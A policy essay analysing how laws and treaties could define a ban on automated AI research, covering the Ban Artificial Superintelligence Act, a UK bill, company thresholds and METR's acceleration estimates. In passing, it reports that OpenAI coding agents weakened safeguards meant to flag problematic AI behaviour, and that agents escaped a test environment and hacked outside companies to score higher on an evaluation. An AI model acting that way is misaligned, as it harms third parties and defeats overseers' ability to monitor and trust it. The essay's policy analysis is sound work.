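# Defining Prohibited Automated AI Research in Treaties and Statutes

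## What a ban on automated AI research would cover

Automated AI research is research or engineering, done by AI systems, that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run. An agent (an AI system that works through a task on a computer by itself) does this when it rewrites training code so that the next model learns faster, or when it plans and runs the experiments behind a new training method. During 2026 the UN human rights chief, campaign groups, members of the US Congress and more than a thousand employees of AI companies called on governments to limit such work, or at least prepare to. To turn any of these calls into law, governments would have to define which work they forbid. That is hard because the same agents on the same computers also fix ordinary software, test models for dangerous behavior and look for ways to make them safer.

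### How developers build and improve a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict text. Developers first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and often use older models to write new examples. Training code then runs this data through the model on thousands of AI chips, adjusting the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Developers usually measure a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take more than 10^26. In a later stage, called post-training, developers reward the model for good answers or finished tasks, which gives it much of its skill as an agent.

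Much of the work happens before the large training run. Researchers try a change to the data or the training method on a small model, compare the result with an unchanged copy, and carry over the changes that help. Engineers write kernels, which are small, heavily used programs that carry out basic calculations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an AI chip. A faster kernel makes every run that uses it cheaper. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves. Once the model is trained, inference and serving code runs it for users. An agent that programs well can attempt nearly all of this work, because nearly all of it is programming or depends on programming.

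Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how work changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on their laptops, as at any technology company. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them into their editors. In 2025 and 2026, they used coding agents that could write and edit entire files. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement from May that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software.

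*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates software engineering from what it calls research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth trying. Its evidence on engineering is strong. The length of software task that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months, and Anthropic's models now speed up model training more than people do under the same time limit. The evidence on taste is less clear. In an open-ended project on an AI safety problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days achieved 23%. The gap is striking, but a project with a score to improve suits AI systems well.

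OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report, covers how the company's own researchers use coding agents in everyday work. The report sorts tasks by how long a person would need for them and estimates the share that agents finished with no human help. That share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving.

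These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed what they assign to agents, so part of the rise since March could come from better delegation. A person also started each task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's position that "humans are still central to AI development". Most of what OpenAI measured is therefore AI-assisted research, in which people choose the questions, judge the results and decide what comes next while AI does parts of the work. Autonomous research, in which AI systems choose, run and judge the experiments with little or no human direction, goes further, but a two-hour task that runs unattended is already a small part of it, and such tasks are getting longer.

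### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Salvaggio quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who described the idea in 1965. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

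People now also use "recursive self-improvement" for much weaker things. In EconoTimes' account of the OpenAI report, it means a process in which AI helps to speed the development of later AI systems, which already happens every working day. Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement "full" when systems can build their own successors entirely, a point that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have put at about 2028 or earlier. Salvaggio, who is skeptical of the whole idea, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. A drafter has to answer that question, because a prohibition has to apply to one of three different things: the agent that writes the code, the model that the code trains, or the company that owns both. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, Jackson describes the practical problem of telling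 routine AI development apart from actual recursive self-improvement.

How much AI already speeds up AI research is in dispute. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated in a November 2026 report for Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. In August, Fist and colleagues found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new, steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Better tests may not settle the matter soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR,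 reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. The same difficulty will affect any rule that uses a measured threshold.

Fist and colleagues describe two worries behind the proposals. The first is that faster progress brings forward dangers such as AI help with biological or cyber attacks, and leaves less time to build defenses. The second is that automation takes people out of the process, so there are fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. In one reported loss of oversight, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes, which cites an OpenAI incident report of October 20.

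### Why a limit on computing power would not be enough

Computing power seems the simplest part of AI development to limit, because chips are physical objects and a regulator can write a maximum number of FLOP per training run into a rule. But a fixed cap won't hold AI development at a given level if better software lets developers get more out of each FLOP. As a rough model, let C be the computation used in a training run and A the efficiency of the training methods, set at 1 for today's methods. What the run achieves then depends on A × C, which researchers often call effective compute. Suppose a law fixes C at 10^26 FLOP and AI agents find improvements that double A every year. After three years A is 8, and a legal run achieves what would have taken 8 × 10^26 FLOP when the law passed. The doubling time is only an illustration, but any steady rate of improvement would make a fixed cap less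 restrictive over time.

Post-training can make a model more capable without another large training run. Better inference code lets a company run more agents on the chips it already has, and those agents can do more research.

However, testing a new training method also takes computation, so a shortage of chips slows software research too. Fist and colleagues cite compute bottlenecks and diminishing returns to research effort as reasons why even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. The effect of a cap therefore depends on what it limits. A cap on a company's total computation would restrict its experiments, but a cap on the size of a single training run would still allow ten thousand small ones, and most new methods start in small experiments. This is why some proposals go beyond chips and restrict the research itself, although research has no convenient unit for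 a drafter to count.

### Who has asked for limits, and in what words

The request that carries the most weight inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published on July 28, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The signers, who soon numbered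 more than 1,300 and included chief executives and chief scientists, did not ask for a ban or define "automated AI development".

OpenAI backed the statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by thezvi about the statement, quotes OpenAI's view that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

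Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, addressed the subject before the Human Rights Council on September 7. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) reports that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" about an existential risk, and Katanich (2026) reports that he called for urgent global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, brought the sharper wording to a wider public. In a September 28 statement, *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), cited Türk in urging countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have made it safe. The scope of this demand is unclear because companies describe recursive self-improvement in such different ways. It covers most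 of what OpenAI's researchers did in October if the term means AI help with building later AI, but it covers nothing that exists yet if the term means systems that build their successors with nobody in charge.

In Congress, the demand comes from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, sums up their proposal as a ban on recursive self-improvement. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill they unveiled on September 23, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as a ban on certain kinds of AI systems, including those that can modify their own functions. These prohibitions differ because a company could use agents to redesign its training methods without owning a system that modifies itself, or own such a system without using agents that way.

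Other lawmakers want to measure automated AI research before banning it. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan wrote the bipartisan Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill would have a federal testing center track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, and would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review. A monitoring law also needs a definition, but a bad one does less harm, because a mistake would produce a useless report rather than make a research program unlawful.

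### The case against a ban

Opponents mostly argue that society would lose the benefits of more capable AI. When Casar and Sanders announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He said more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Castro was objecting to a bill that would also pause advanced AI development in general. His argument is weaker against a ban on automated AI research alone, since people could still improve AI themselves. It gets stronger as agents take over more of the work, because a ban on automated research then comes close to a ban on progress at the present speed.

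A second objection is that a domestic pause could let rival countries get ahead. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and repeated an earlier objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own appetite for risk. That is an argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the worry about China. Axios describes the same problem among AI companies, none of which wants to slow down alone. A national statute can solve it for companies because it binds them all at once, but only a treaty could solve it for countries. The bill's sponsors seem to agree, since the bill would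 direct the government to seek one.

Some people accept the danger but distrust the proposed remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Fist and colleagues call "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and they warn against building a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. They propose instead that government specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing models. Innovation as a whole would not need to slow down. The plan is attractive, but it depends entirely on being able to specify those activities.

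### What a legal definition does

When a statute defines a term, judges apply that definition even where it departs from common usage. Companies plan around it, and prosecutors have to prove that the conduct fits it. The wording matters more than usual in a prohibition, since American courts strike down criminal statutes that leave ordinary people guessing at what they forbid. Congress used to be able to write a loose term and count on an expert agency to define it. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has since told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Congress can still let an agency define a term, but it now has to say so expressly.

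A treaty's definition binds governments, and each government then writes its own statute to implement it. Often no court has the power to settle what the words mean. Under the general law of treaties, the parties interpret the text in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, unless they agreed on a special one. "Recursive self-improvement" has no settled ordinary meaning. If two governments promised to forbid it, one could ban all AI-written training code while the other banned only laboratories with no people in them, and each would accuse the other of cheating. The definition also determines what inspectors may ask to see. Correcting it later usually requires the parties' consent, which is slow to obtain when the share of tasks that agents finish alone can double in seven months.

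Lawyers call a rule overbroad if it covers conduct it should allow, and underinclusive if it misses conduct it was meant to cover. Fist and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI to accelerate AI research, and "fully automated AI R&D" for a process that AI systems run from end to end. Both definitions work well enough in a policy paper, but each would cause problems in a ban. The first would be overbroad, because it would cover every OpenAI researcher who uses a coding agent, including those working on safety. Losing the agents would be a large loss. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would rather give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people. The second definition would be underinclusive, because a company could let agents run the whole laboratory and still comply by having one person approve the plan each week.

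A badly drafted rule can be too broad and too narrow at once. A ban on "AI systems that write training code" would apply to a student whose editor completes a line of a homework script, but not to an agent that picks all the training data and writes no code. Which fault matters more depends on what a person fears. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years will accept a rule that is much too broad to avoid one gap, while Castro would count every delayed medicine against the rule.

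A definition can be based on any of four things. The first is capability, meaning what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone has it do so; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act works this way. The second is purpose, or what the research is for, and the third is output, or what the research produces, such as a measured gain in training efficiency. Both matter in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. The fourth is how far people direct the work, the question that the Human Control Over AI Act raises. For example, a company's agent might rewrite a kernel overnight and cut the cost of training by 5%. Under a capability-based definition, the company's position would depend on what the agent could do in tests, and would be the same if the agent had not run that night. Under a purpose-based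 definition, it would depend on whether the engineer wanted cheaper training or was trying to fix a bug. Under an output-based definition, it would depend on the 5% reduction. Under a definition based on human direction, someone would have to find out whether the engineer chose the task and read the new code before it went into use.

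## Defining the ban by what a system can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493, bans AI systems based on what they can do. Del Schlangen, who criticized the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, says Casar pointed to it when an interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. Casar hopes the new Congress will take up a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. S. 5493 expires with the current Congress in January 2027, but its definitions are the obvious starting point for a successor.

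### The wording of S. 5493

The bill permanently forbids anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nearly three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had outlined a wider test in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Neither description specifies which humans to compare systems with. This matters because current models beat the average adult at many mental tasks but beat the best specialist at far fewer.

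The bill also creates a second category, below superintelligence, that matters more for automated AI research. A "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A system with even one such characteristic falls under the ban. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

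"Could lead to" is very loose, since a longer memory or a cheaper way of training could lead to superintelligence. If the six characteristics are only examples, the ban covers anything a prosecutor can plausibly connect with superintelligence. If they are the whole list, the phrase adds little and a drafter could delete it.

The ban prohibits any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor characteristic, and it counts deployment inside a company. Including internal deployment is good drafting, because automated AI research happens inside the companies, often with models that the public can't yet use, and a ban on public release alone would miss most of it. The ban on possession is much broader. It would apply to a university that has downloaded the weights of such a model, and perhaps to a cloud company that stores them for a customer. The ban on funding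 clearly covers investors and might cover subscribers.

Both Reason and Roll Call describe the ban as applying to systems that "display" a characteristic. That verb could matter a lot in court, because a model that could run a research program but has never been asked to arguably has the capacity without displaying it. A company could then protect itself by not testing. Any ban based on capability therefore needs to be paired with a duty to test, or companies will have a reason not to find out what their systems can do.

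The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. The largest training runs already use more than ten times that. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The compute threshold is easy to apply, since a company knows how many operations it used, but it isn't tied to research ability. Like any fixed cap, it would also become less restrictive as training methods improved.

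A person who violated the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, in some cases for recklessness alone, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Whether the ban covers models already in use

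Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw models that frontier companies have already built, and quotes its sponsors as evidence. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both characteristics. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier, so a model that automates research is covered even if the effect is small.

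The sponsors' best reply is that "automate" refers to the whole process of AI research and development. On that reading, a model that writes training code while people choose the experiments has automated some tasks, but the process still depends on people. Two habits of American courts support this reading, and a press release carries little weight against either. Judges try to interpret a statute so that every word adds to its meaning. If automating any part of research were enough, "greatly accelerate" would add almost nothing, because AI speeds up research mainly by automating parts of it. Judges also tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

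The narrow reading also avoids some absurd results, such as banning programs that train many small neural networks and pick the best design. Researchers have used such programs for about a decade. They automate a piece of AI research, but few people would call them precursors to superintelligence.

But this reply creates serious problems for the sponsors. If "automate" means the whole process, a company can avoid that half of the clause by keeping a few people in the laboratory. The ban then depends on the other half, "greatly accelerate", which has no numerical threshold. The sponsors would also have to explain why they told the public that today's models automate research if they meant something else by the word in the bill.

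They could instead accept Schlangen's point and say that the ban is meant to cover current models. That would be consistent with the pause and with Sanders's stated view that companies are losing control of their systems. It fits less well with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Unlike a pause, a ban on possession requires someone to delete or change existing models.

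Removing research ability from a model may not be practical. Sanders and Casar would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model once the offending ability was gone. A developer can try to leave dangerous virology out of the training data, but research ability consists of programming, mathematics, reading papers and noticing when a result looks wrong. Without those skills, a model would be poor at nearly everything else.

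A ban could also exempt existing models. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994, which defined forbidden items partly by lists of features, let people keep and sell large magazines made before it took effect. A similar clause for AI would let a hospital or university keep its current model but stop anyone from building a stronger one. Its weakness is that it would also exempt the models now doing AI research.

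### The British bill

In the United Kingdom, the campaign group ControlAI took a different approach, drafting a bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the text as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and its second reading is set for November 13, 2026. It is a private member's bill, meaning it comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support.

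The British test of superintelligence covers a system that can cause serious damage to national security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It does not compare machines with people, so a model that surpassed every mathematician alive would fall outside it unless the model could also defeat the police, the courts or the army. This is closer to what the campaigners fear than a score on cognitive tasks, and it resembles the second half of the American definition. But it is very hard to prove in advance that a system meets the test, because nobody can run a realistic trial of whether it could render a government ineffective. A court would have to rely on experts' predictions from smaller tests. Some of those tests could mislead, since a good hacking tool can disable a public authority for a week without being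 superintelligent.

The British draft handles precursors to superintelligence more carefully than S. 5493 does. ControlAI describes a bill that would prohibit superintelligence, enforce the ban on development with new criminal offenses, and "monitor and restrict" precursors. S. 5493 forbids people to develop or possess either superintelligence or its precursors. A graded response suits an ability that develops gradually. If regulators misjudge whether a model can accelerate AI research, the company might face extra inspections or limits on use under the British approach, while its staff might face prison under the American one. But the British approach requires someone to decide which restrictions apply at which level, and until they do, "restrict" could cover almost any measure.

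### The thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies wrote capability thresholds for AI research before legislators did. Their safety frameworks are voluntary policies that describe dangerous abilities and the precautions for each. The companies revise these frameworks often. The table paraphrases versions from 2025.

| Company and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Main response |
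| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stronger security at the lower level; a halt to further development at the higher one until suitable safeguards exist |
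| Anthropic, May 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | The model can bring about two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Stronger security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The model can speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security for the weights, and a review before deployment |

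Some of these thresholds compare the model with a worker, and others measure the speed of progress. The worker comparison is easier to picture and to test, but it becomes outdated as the job changes. An entry-level researcher who directs agents all day does different work from one who wrote code by hand in 2024. The speed measure avoids that problem but requires people to agree on how to measure progress. Anthropic quantified progress using effective training compute, the combination of computation and efficiency described earlier, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of that growth is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, so a thousandfold increase in a single year would meet the threshold.

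A drafter could define "greatly accelerate" as a speedup by a factor of two, following Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or by a factor of five, following OpenAI. The difference is large enough to decide whether the most advanced companies are breaking the law.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in September, presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quoted OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" and Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause the scaling of models or delay their deployment if safeguards fell behind. This is a fair argument for making thresholds binding but a weaker one for the precursor ban, because the lower thresholds in these frameworks mostly call for stronger security and more scrutiny, and none makes possession of the model the offense.

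A threshold also works differently when the company bound by it does the measuring. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible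 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This doesn't show bad faith, since 1.97 is less than two. But if the factor of two had been a threshold in a criminal statute, the company's freedom to operate would have depended on a difference of 0.03 in an estimate with a far larger margin of error.

### How evaluators measure the ability

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists several kinds of non-public evidence that Anthropic has relied on: internal suites of AI research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use the models.

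In a research test, evaluators give the model an AI research task, such as making a small training run faster, with fixed time and computing power, and compare its result with what skilled people achieved. This comes closest to measuring "capacity", because evaluators can do it before anyone uses the model for real research. But the result depends heavily on the test conditions. The same weights do better with good software tools, more time and several attempts, and a thousand copies working together may manage what one can't. A statute that refers to a system's capacity without fixing those conditions lets each side choose the conditions that suit it.

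Surveys are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated. People who enjoy working with an agent may overestimate how much time it saves them.

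The remaining method is to check whether models are improving faster than before. METR did this in the fullest outside assessment of the question so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic employees in about fifteen sessions and studied the company's own figures on test scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and how much its people used AI. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

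The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's method treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. An analyst can then plot each model's C against its date and see how steeply the line rises. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025 and found that the later one was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

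Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, to explain the gap. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

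METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted material to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions in general terms. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so full publication would probably not have settled the argument. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as AI systems being developed around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the limit to "well-specified tasks".

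### Whether METR's figures could settle "greatly accelerate"

The 1.9 figure covers Anthropic's progress from all causes, while the bill concerns what an AI system contributes. METR thought other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and METR attributed 80% of that increase, or 0.72, to AI. AI alone would therefore bring the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation gives about 1.4 to 2.4 across the confidence interval, and about 1.3 if the all-developer figure is the right one. This split is rough because AI help and extra computing power make each other more useful.

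An ordinary speaker might well say that a factor of 1.7 counts as "greatly," just as a factory owner whose output rose 70% in a year would call the increase great. A defense lawyer would answer that every company threshold expressed as a speed starts at a factor of two, and that METR itself would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3. Further measurement cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about the meaning of "greatly."

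Even if the statute included a number, METR's figures would not closely match what the charge requires. METR compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when its researchers already had AI help, so the total effect of AI compared with no AI must be larger than 1.7. The bill sets no baseline for the comparison. METR also measured a whole company over a year, during which staff used a series of models, a great deal of computing power and their own expertise. A prosecutor would have to show that one particular system had the capacity to cause the change. A rival with the same system but fewer chips and worse engineers might see no acceleration at all.

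Whether METR's report is sufficient evidence depends on the standard of proof. A regulator could reasonably decide to inspect a laboratory based on the report today, because it indicates that a substantial speed-up is more likely than not. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the report does not provide because the plausible range for the speed-up begins at 1.1. Redaction is the easier problem for a statute, since an American court can order a company to produce documents and keep them sealed. Treaty inspectors would have that power only if the treaty gave it to them.

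A workable version of the clause would replace "greatly accelerate" with a factor, a baseline period and a test procedure. It might cover a system that, on a specified set of research tasks with a specified budget, produces improvements twice as fast as a specified team working without it. People could still dispute whether the tasks resemble real research, and someone would have to replace the tasks as models learned to do them all. But a company could find out before training its next model whether it was likely to be breaking the law.

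### Acting early, and the cost of doing so

The strongest reason to accept these difficulties is timing. A rule based on results can apply only after research has produced something, which people who fear an intelligence explosion think may be too late. METR's November 2026 report, for example, measured a change that began around October 2025, and Anthropic used the year in between to build better models. A rule based on whether a system can do AI research could stop the system before it began work on its successor. The rule would also apply regardless of the developer's intent or marketing, so a developer would gain nothing by calling its agent a general office assistant.

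The most serious flaw in this definition is that it ignores how a system is used. S. 5493 treats a model that can do AI research much as the law treats a nuclear weapon, and its sponsors compare their penalties with those for developing one unlawfully. Unlike a nuclear weapon, though, such a model has everyday uses. A model good enough to speed up AI research can also find security flaws in a bank's software or analyze a hospital's clinical trial, so the bank and the hospital would possess a forbidden system even if neither ever trained a model. As general models improve, more of them will pass any fixed test of research ability, including cheap ones that anyone can download, and a ban on possession meant for a handful of laboratories would then apply to millions of computers.

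A capability test is much easier to defend as a trigger for duties than as the definition of the offense. If a system passed the test, the law could require its developer to report it, secure its weights and keep records of any AI research it does, while the bank and the hospital carried on as before. The prohibition would then have to apply to the research, and the drafter would have to define that research without relying on the capability test.

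## Defining the ban by the purpose or the result of the research

A drafter who wants to forbid research without restricting the AI systems themselves can define the research by its purpose or its results. Either definition would exempt a hospital that uses a powerful model to analyze clinical trials. A purpose clause can apply from the first day of a project, but it depends on evidence of what the researchers intended. A results clause depends on measurements that nobody can make until the research is done.

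### Proving a purpose

Suppose a statute forbids research "for the purpose of improving frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable general models. A prosecutor would have to show that the accused did research rather than maintenance, and that the research concerned frontier systems. The statute could define "research" and "frontier systems". The prosecutor would also have to prove a mental state, the intent to improve those systems.

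American criminal law often distinguishes purpose from knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model rules that many states have partly adopted, people act purposely when they aim at a result and knowingly when they are practically certain that it will follow. An engineer who investigates a fault in the training code may be sure that the fix will also make the next model cheaper to train, but her purpose is to fix the fault, so the clause doesn't cover her. If the drafter wrote "knowing that it will improve" instead, the clause would cover most technical work at a frontier company, because nearly all of it helps the next model somehow and the staff know it.

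Few people write down a purpose once it is a crime, so prosecutors would have to infer it from budgets, messages and bonuses. Agents make this easier in one respect, because a human researcher can keep a goal private, while an agent's instructions have to be typed and usually remain in the company's logs. But instructions get vaguer as agents become more capable. If a manager tells a group of agents to cut the company's computing bill, and they respond by redesigning the training method, no person had the purpose that the statute describes. A purpose clause therefore gets weaker as people direct less of the research, even though a ban on automated research is meant to prevent that shift.

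Treaty inspectors would have less evidence of intent than prosecutors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, several of which could help reveal intent. Inspectors could interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can already interview staff at chemical plants. Employees from different divisions could sign statements that no forbidden work is under way, which Scher considers cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A government running a secret project can also write plans that make the project look innocent.

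Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoids the need to prove purpose by presuming it. AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This could work well between governments, because they would count FLOP instead of arguing about motives. It would fail in an American criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove intent and a judge can't order the jury to presume it. The presumption also doesn't apply to research that stays below the limits.

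The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a purpose clause. Such a clause covers failed experiments as well as successful ones. It also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so legislators would not have to keep amending a list of banned methods.

### Mixed and changing aims

How a purpose-based ban treats research with mixed aims depends on its wording. For example, a team may be trying to reduce the memory a model needs for long documents. Safety researchers want this so that they can study long conversations at lower cost, the company also wants to train its next model on longer documents, and the funding request mentions both reasons. Under a "sole purpose" test, the team is safe, and so is anyone else who can cite a second reason. Under a "primary purpose" test, a court has to weigh the two aims, and both sides will have written evidence. Under an "a purpose" test, the team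 has broken the law.

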